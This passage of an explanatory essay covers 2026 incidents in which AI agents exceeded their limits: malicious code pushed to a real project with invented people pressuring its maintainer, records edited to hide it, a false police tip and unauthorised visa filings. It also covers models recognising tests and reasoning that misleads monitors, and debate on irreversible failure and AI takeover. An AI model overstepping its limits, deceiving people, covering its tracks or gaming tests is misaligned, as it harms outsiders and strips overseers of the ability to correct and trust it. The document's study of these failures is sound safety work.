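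Commenters on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to these terms. One argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, and asked for the access that the NTSB gets. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that, while writing the report, they had considered whether harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators, but they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them much more data, which makes it less likely that the company was hiding what the agents had done. The findings on scale and motive are therefore fairly strong, but the report provides almost no basis for judging OpenAI.

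### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

In an exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models, AI agents had to find protected data in a simulated computer network. To test the full extent of the models' abilities, AISI left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* dates the first unauthorised actions to 25 July, so they had gone on for up to three days.

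In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's limits. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no harm from these actions, but wrote that in several cases the outcome had depended on people's vigilance rather than on any technical barrier.

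Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. That rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way, because the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions and accounts online for others attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

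AISI investigated its own test, which a safety board would avoid, but it was frank about its mistakes. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". That judgement may have been right at first and become wrong as the models improved, whereas Boeing's rating of the MD-11's bearing was wrong from the start. AISI had no system for watching evaluations as they ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring. Some prompts also wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, but this cannot fully explain the agents' behaviour, because they exceeded the limits even in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

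Anthropic did its own analysis in parallel. A few researchers at each organisation could read the complete logs, and AISI is sharing them with METR for an independent review. AISI's team could see Mythos 5's full written reasoning and run the model again, but knew little about how Anthropic had trained it.

### The false tip and the visa applications

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several more unintended actions by its models. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

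In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip saying it remembered seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, though the page did not describe a suspect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not told it to avoid forms. The website flagged the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up.

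Anthropic noticed the tip in late September. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police criticised the company for taking two months. The delay was 81 days, counted from the day of the tip. Anthropic was unaware of the tip for most of that time, so a promise to report faster would have shortened the delay only slightly.

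Such events are hard to find because a company's models produce so many logs. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a fourth case, from January, which staff found in August while collecting logs for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million logs, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged. On 9 September Anthropic reported that it had found no other incident as severe. It noticed the false police tip only later that month. A search for serious break-ins can easily miss a harmful message sent through an ordinary web form.

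Only Anthropic investigated these events, and the public knows little beyond what the company published. As a precaution, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its monitoring worked.

### Rerunning the agent with different information

Because an AI model is software, investigators can copy it, return it to the same point in its task, change one fact and repeat the experiment many times. Crash investigators can rebuild a machine, as the engineers at Farnborough did with the Comet's cabin, and put other pilots in a simulator, but they can't return the Lion Air crew to the cockpit with a description of MCAS to see whether they would survive.

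*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test an explanation for AISI's incident. Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the test. If this belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack.

During long tasks, a model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 steps. Another program simulated the internet's responses, so nothing reached the real world. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the test allowed it.

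After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of bounds, but even with all 16, it went ahead every time. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", this order usually prevented the attack, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. AISI had given no such order in the original test.

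The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", finding bad arguments for whatever allowed it to complete the task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also use. The better reason to suspect bias is that Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers recorded supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated, but this is weaker evidence, because the maintainer was real and mistaken arguments would tend to support that idea even without bias.

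Investigators can do such experiments only while they have access to the model. Wijk and colleagues could not test how the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have behaved if they had known how the scorer worked, because OpenAI had shut down the main model.

### Models that suspect a test

AISI also turned the incident into a standard test with 100 simulated scenarios. It ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, as described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The table shows the results for eight models, all with their cyberattack filters switched off, and the main reason each model gave in its written reasoning for not going through with an attack.

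| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
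| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have continued.

The low rates for newer Claude models have a different problem. Those models suspected much more often that someone was testing their behaviour, and a model that suspects this may behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose that a model never attacks when it suspects a test and attacks with probability a when it does not. If it suspects a test in a fraction s of runs, then

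observed rate = (1 − s) × a

In December 2026 AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in such a test in 96% of cases. For illustration, with s at 96%, an observed attack rate of 1% would be consistent with a model that attacks in 25% of the situations it believes are real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were safer or just better at recognising tests.

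Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of its runs, so its high rate is more reliable than its successors' low ones. GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to interpret because the model said in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and a model that believes nothing is real may attack more readily than it would on the real internet. But models can be wrong about this, as Mythos 5 was when it said the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommended taking bad behaviour seriously even when a model calls its surroundings simulated.

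### When the reasoning is not visible

All of these investigations relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. METR's team learned from it that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, which would have been hard to infer from their actions. Boeing's emails were similarly useful in the MAX inquiries because they recorded what people thought before anyone knew the outcome. But a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe what caused its behaviour. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

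A model's misleading reasoning can also cause monitoring systems to miss bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues noted that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in an earlier incident at the company, because the model's false justification made its actions look acceptable.

AISI's December report suggests that this evidence is getting worse. Newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down, and they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. AISI concluded that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's written reasoning. If the trend continues, investigators could still rerun an agent and count how often it attacks, but they would find it harder to learn why.

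### What companies have to report

The rules in force did not guarantee that anyone outside the companies would hear about these episodes. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report certain safety incidents within 15 days. Officials said the Hugging Face breach did not reach the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI governance think tank. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation of such an incident, or require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry.

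New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, as The Paypers reported in November. A short deadline helps only if the incident counts as critical and the company has noticed it. If the 72 hours start at discovery, the deadline would not have applied during the roughly ten weeks when Anthropic did not know about the police tip.

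In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance: the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Hoefer explains that it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had put in place, even if no outsider is harmed. It does not count if an outsider manipulated the agent into the action. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and look for root causes before restarting a system.

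That definition fits the Hugging Face breach well, since OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. It fits the police tip less well. Anthropic had not forbidden the model to submit forms, so it is debatable whether the model compromised any limit. A definition based on an operator's limits can exclude harm that occurs because the operator forgot to set one.

GovAI's brief, published in September, makes seven recommendations. Governments should require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would cover all three of the 2026 episodes. Serious cases should be investigated independently. Developers should have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to its owner; the police apparently learned that an AI had written the tip only when Anthropic told them. GovAI also wants legal protection, tested in pilot schemes, for companies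 that report early and candidly. Developers should have to plan how they will fix failures, and there should be follow-up checks and a way to share lessons across the industry.

### Should candid reports be protected?

The case for protection is that people say less when their words can be used against them, as the FAA found before NASA took over collecting pilots' reports. Hoefer points out that a useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew, which is the same information a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. Companies that expect a lawsuit therefore have a reason to investigate less thoroughly or write less down.

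Courts and victims have good reasons to want those details. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Whether it was foreseeable depends largely on how OpenAI's staff had interpreted the earlier message boards, which METR's investigation did not cover. Cruise's incomplete reports are also a reason not to rely on companies to volunteer the worst facts.

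Under one possible compromise, a company could report early without having its own conclusions used against it in a lawsuit, but its logs and emails would stay available to courts. This would not satisfy a company that fears what its logs would show, but protecting the logs too would leave victims with little way to find out what happened.

Protection from lawsuits would also not have solved the main problem METR's team faced, which was that OpenAI withheld details and they had no legal right to see anything. Where the team gave OpenAI's reason for withholding details, it was to protect intellectual property. An investigator with the NTSB's subpoena power could demand confidential material, even if some of it had to stay unpublished. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that members of both US parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI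 incidents in November. Without the power to compel evidence, such a board would depend on the companies' cooperation, as METR did.

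## The argument that some AI failures would leave no chance to learn, 2002 to 2026

Investigators could study the AI agents that exceeded their limits in 2026 because people had stopped the agents, kept most of the logs and stayed in charge. Several writers on AI risk argue that a much more capable system could fail in a way that leaves nobody in that position. They have in mind an *irreversible failure*, one after which nobody can repair the harm or make a corrected second attempt. Their argument has five steps:

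1. Some dangerous flaws in complex technology show only in real use, because tests never match real use exactly.
2. Societies correct many of these flaws by investigating the first disaster.
3. After an irreversible failure, nobody could investigate and try again.
4. Therefore, if a technology could fail irreversibly, people have to find its flaws some other way, before the first disaster.
5. Advanced AI could fail irreversibly.

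People disagree about whether AI could fail irreversibly and, if it could, whether smaller failures would reveal the danger first. Few dispute that tests miss some flaws, or that nobody can learn from a disaster if no one is left to act on it.

### From Bostrom to Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to handle car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters by trial and error, because these happened repeatedly and humanity always recovered. Existential risks offer "no opportunity to learn from errors", so Bostrom considered a wait-and-see approach unworkable. One of the risks he listed was a superintelligent AI with badly chosen goals.

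Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk was the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some of the bomb's builders had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as a risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time. A trial explosion could not have settled the question safely, so the builders had to rely on calculation.

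Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, likewise wrote that existential risks require "foresight rather than trial and error". In the Axios article *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), he added that trial and error works only while people still feel the pain of failure. Humanity handled COVID-19 badly despite having been through many epidemics, including far deadlier ones, so trial and error can disappoint even where it is available.

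Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the argument to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide AI development into two periods, "Before" and "After". In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing its goals, so people can observe its failures and correct them. In the second, an AI would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Methods that developers can test only in the first period have to work in the second.

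Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can still overpower him, so his good behaviour proves little. A reader quoted this comparison in the online discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*.

This goes further than Bostrom's version. An AI might recognise a test and have a reason to behave well until it ends, whereas a bearing in an engine mount cracks the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers occasionally succeed on the first try, but they think this takes a solid understanding of the system and that AI researchers lack it.

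### Downer's explanation of why airliners are reliable

John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, described a similar problem in aviation. Testing cannot demonstrate a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, yet airliners achieve roughly that. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), Downer asked how this is possible, and he developed his answer in the book *Rational Accidents* (2024).

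A test is informative only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and engineers cannot be sure they know all of those ways. To check that an engine can survive a bird strike, for example, testers fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still argue about which species to use, how many and at what speed. Most engineering can tolerate such doubts, but when engineers are estimating a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, even a small mistake about what matters can ruin the estimate.

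Downer uses the term *rational accident* for a failure that results from a reasonable but mistaken belief. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) illustrates the idea with Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost part of its roof in 1988. Downer does not claim that all accidents are like this, and in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* he attributes the 737 MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings.

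Downer gives three reasons for airliners' reliability. Airliners fly so many hours that rare faults eventually appear, the industry investigates those faults and makes specific corrections, and it changes its designs slowly enough that old corrections still apply to new aircraft. For example, manufacturers stood to save a lot of fuel by using electronic flight controls and composite materials, but they waited until military aircraft had used both for decades. Downer argues that when the FAA certifies a new airliner, it is really relying on the record of earlier ones, even if the paperwork suggests otherwise.

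Many people died while the aviation industry was learning to prevent accidents. Downer's *Book Review* (2017) of a study of airline near misses notes that commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one per million miles. At that rate, about one in every 400 flights from New York to Los Angeles, a distance of roughly 2,500 miles, would have a fatal accident. Aviation could still improve because no crash threatened people's ability to build more aircraft.

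Downer uses Concorde to show what happens without a stable design. The supersonic airliner had a new wing shape, new alloys and an unusually high cruising altitude, and it crashed once in about 50,000 flights. By his figures, Boeing 737s made 232 million flights in the same period and would have crashed about 4,600 times at Concorde's rate. But with only one crash to go on, Concorde's true rate could have been anywhere from one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million. His better example is nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied for anyone to check predictions about them against experience.

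Downer concludes that anyone who wants the same assurance for a fundamentally different design "would have to start almost from the beginning". An unfamiliar technology may be very safe, but its makers cannot use the airliner's record as evidence of that. AI developers lack a stable design, though they have plenty of service experience, since ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025.

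### What learning from an accident requires

Inquiries into earlier accidents led to corrections because five conditions at least partly held. Advanced AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

| Condition | In earlier accidents | With advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors who can act | Regulators and manufacturers survived every crash | True in 2026; an AI takeover would end it |
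| Preserved evidence | Flight recorders, wreckage and emails | Detailed logs, but agents faked entries in some, and newer models write down less of their reasoning |
| An independent investigator | Safety boards, some with subpoena power | Mostly developers themselves, or outsiders they invite |
| Power to stop use | The FAA could ground the MAX | Developers can shut down their own systems, but not stolen copies |
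| A similar next version | The corrected MAX was still a 737 | New models arrive within months and can do more |

An irreversible failure, by definition, either kills everyone or leaves the survivors powerless. The other conditions for learning from an accident can be missing even when everyone survives. The lack of an independent investigator is the easiest gap to close, because governments could create one and give it the power to demand evidence.

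Stopping use could be much harder. Paul Christiano formerly led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he argued that AI companies' security is too weak to keep a very powerful model, or the methods for building it, from leaking. If a company paused for safety reasons, somebody else might continue. According to a lecture reported by Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, a capable AI could also recruit human allies, and the public might not know whether an AI, a company or the government was causing the trouble. These are predictions. In the 2026 incidents, people did stop the agents, though not at once.

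It is also unclear how far lessons from one model apply to the next. In AISI's simulations, Claude Mythos 5.1 attacked about 200 times less often than the closely related Mythos 5, and researchers could not tell whether it was safer or just better at recognising tests.

### Would smaller failures come first?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, doubts that AI will have a single threshold between Before and After. Barak (2025), in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares describe accidents in reactors and spacecraft but leave out the successes.

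In the discussion below the post, Barak adapts the story of Bob. In his version, there are many Bobs, each a little more capable than the last, who start with an intern's tasks, then manage teams, and perhaps later run a town. Disaster could come without warning only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak also thinks a model is unlikely to care only about taking over the world, identify with its successors, and wait several generations for one of them to act. He expects a tendency to deceive to grow or shrink gradually, and to become visible in real use long before it could kill everyone. If people fail anyway, he thinks it will be because they "had many shots and missed them all".

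Even an AI that wants power could give people a warning, by trying to take over and failing. Another participant pointed out that a system with only a 10% chance of success might still try, because it expects a newer model to replace it.

Laboratory tests might also substitute for accidents. One commenter noted that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The differences between two environments may not matter, so a test can be informative even if it is unlike real use. AISI's reruns of Mythos 5, which tested one explanation for its attack, show how informative such experiments can be.

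Other writers concentrate on failures that people can recover from, which include every AI failure so far. A company could correct its software after each one, even when people had died. The older methods look promising for these cases. Macrae (2023), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, argues that those who govern AI safety should learn from air crash investigators. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, recommend lessons from past disasters that AI developers have yet to apply, such as keeping track of who is responsible for each requirement. Their advice is useful whether or not AI can also fail irreversibly, but it does not answer the argument, because even one irreversible failure would leave no chance to learn from it.

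The best answer to the laboratory argument is that power gives an AI a reason to change its behaviour. A machine shipped to Australia has nothing to gain by breaking there. An AI that wants power but cannot take it has a reason to cooperate, and it loses that reason once it can take power. Researchers could simulate such an opportunity, but a capable system might recognise the simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares add that any inference from its laboratory behaviour depends on a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and nobody has tested such a theory.

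A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that AI systems have a dangerous tendency. Let h be the probability that it shows only once a system could succeed in taking over. If it is not hidden in this way, let w be the chance that each earlier generation of models reveals it. The probability of getting no warning in k generations is then

h + (1 − h) × (1 − w)^k

With w at 50% and ten generations, the second part is at most 0.1%, so a warning is almost certain if h is zero. If h is 10%, the chance of no warning stays just above 10%, however many generations come first. Barak in effect argues that h is very small, because hiding perfectly is hard. Yudkowsky and Soares think h could be large, because hiding is the sensible strategy.

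Evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI agents misbehaved openly in several tests, so at least some bad tendencies can be seen early. But newer models often identify a situation as a possible test, and they would need that ability to hide bad tendencies.

The speed of progress also affects how much people could learn from each generation of AI. Barak assumed that the length of task AI can complete would roughly quadruple every year. METR reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. A hundredfold increase would take a little over three years at Barak's rate and about two at METR's, which leaves less time to learn, but still some. Christiano has described a faster scenario, in which AI goes from having moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months.

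Some of the disagreement is about sudden changes. In the book's fictional scenario, a model called Sable becomes dangerous during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Barak does not believe that a safety method could work one day and fail completely after such a short run. His critics replied that methods that look good under light optimisation often fail when developers optimise harder. Barak accepts that problems can get worse at larger scales but expects measurements to show this.

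The objection Barak takes most seriously is that people could see the warnings and explain them away. NASA and Thiokol did this with Challenger's O-rings, accepting slightly worse damage after each safe return. One participant in the discussion worried that AI researchers would mistake a falling rate of bad behaviour for progress, when the remaining cases might just be harder to detect. A review in Lawfare judged the book's main thesis unproven. The questions it found unsettled included what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

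### How people read the 2026 incidents

Christiano considers the incidents evidence for the argument. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, he pointed to a long-standing theory that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, could lead AI agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they had done. He wrote that public evidence from recent incidents showed this was more than a theoretical possibility.

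Two months later he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and that a takeover would be something like a coin flip if companies developed AI as fast as they could. He also said that in the previous three to six months people had seen "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that the lecture also covered the Hugging Face breach.

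Christiano told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. He also gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace, and thought no single existing approach had better than even odds of controlling it. Multiplying the two gives about 17%, so his figures are roughly consistent. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him giving a higher figure, "maybe 20 percent", but for any misaligned AI problem serious enough to end normal life within a year. These are all one expert's judgements, and there have been no past AI takeovers to check them against.

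Wilkins was unconvinced and asked why someone who believed this would sit on OpenAI's board. The question concerns Christiano's consistency and has little bearing on the risk. One plausible answer is that a person who thinks a company is dangerous may want a say in how it is run. Christiano had said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a calmer view in September. Gizchina's *Sam Altman Says AI Accidents Are Unavoidable* (2026) reports that he expected accidents and suggested public reporting modelled on aviation. Such reporting makes sense for survivable accidents, but it would be a poor plan for an irreversible one, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

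The incidents fit Barak's expectations as well as Christiano's. Barak had predicted visible failures of growing size, and the breach of Hugging Face was larger than any similar case that investigators had described before. But he had also said that researchers needed to study the possibility that separate AIs would communicate by hidden means, and OpenAI's agents communicated without permission before they attacked Hugging Face. His argument is weaker if many copies of a model can coordinate, because their combined power could grow much faster than any one copy's.

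The agents were trying to learn how an automated scorer worked, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they were trying to seize lasting power. The incidents are therefore good evidence that AI systems will break rules and deceive people to complete a task, but weaker evidence that a system would try to take over. They cannot show how many worse tendencies remain hidden, but they are evidence against the idea that every dangerous tendency will stay hidden until it is too late.

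### What could replace learning from disaster

One proposed substitute is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The calculations before the first atomic test served a similar purpose and proved correct, but they relied on well-tested physics. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model will behave.

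Safety cases can also be wrong. Downer notes that safety assessments for the Fukushima nuclear plant relied on mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and about whether backup generators would fail independently. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case missed serious dangers, partly because its writers assumed an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

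The chance of such mistakes limits how much reassurance a safety case can provide. Suppose that one puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, but has a 1% chance of containing a serious error, and that the risk would be one in 100 if it did. The real risk is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the stated figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. More detailed calculations inside the safety case would not help much, whereas an outsider who looked for errors might.

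*Staged release* means giving a system to a few users, or letting it do only limited tasks, and widening its use if nothing goes wrong. Airliner manufacturers benefited from something like this when they let military aircraft try new technology first. Barak's case for learning gradually also depends on it. It works best for faults that are fairly common and easy to see. If 30,000 people used a model for a month without a serious failure, the rule of three would give 95% confidence only that the rate was no higher than one failure per 10,000 users a month. At that rate, 800 million users would have 80,000 failures a month. A limited release also cannot show how a system will behave once it has more power, and it cannot prevent failures that happen before any release, as the Hugging Face breach did.

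Outside review has a short but encouraging record. AISI recorded simulated attacks when it tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which gave OpenAI a chance to act first. Reviewers still depend on developers for access, as METR's team did at OpenAI. They also depend on models behaving the same way when they recognise a test.

A participant in the discussion of Barak's post proposed a stricter condition, that before building more capable models, developers should show that current ones almost never lie in their written reasoning, delete users' code or fail at similar tasks well within their abilities. Developers could check this now, without waiting for a disaster. But another participant warned that reducing measured failures to near zero could hide a problem without solving it.

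Christiano wants developers to slow down before the evidence of danger becomes conclusive. He argued in Toronto that "we may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough", and that the industry should stop training bigger, smarter models until it can slow down when it needs to. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano also wants the companies to stop work on better algorithms right away. In Downer's terms, this would give AI some of the design stability of airliners, so lessons from one model would stay relevant for longer.

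Aircraft manufacturers accepted slow change partly because crashes are bad for business and none of them could gain much by taking the risk alone. AI companies have a stronger incentive to continue development, since each expects that if it stopped, a rival would continue. Christiano acknowledges this problem and is especially worried that the United States might not conclude that further development is unsafe until an adversary has obtained the technology.
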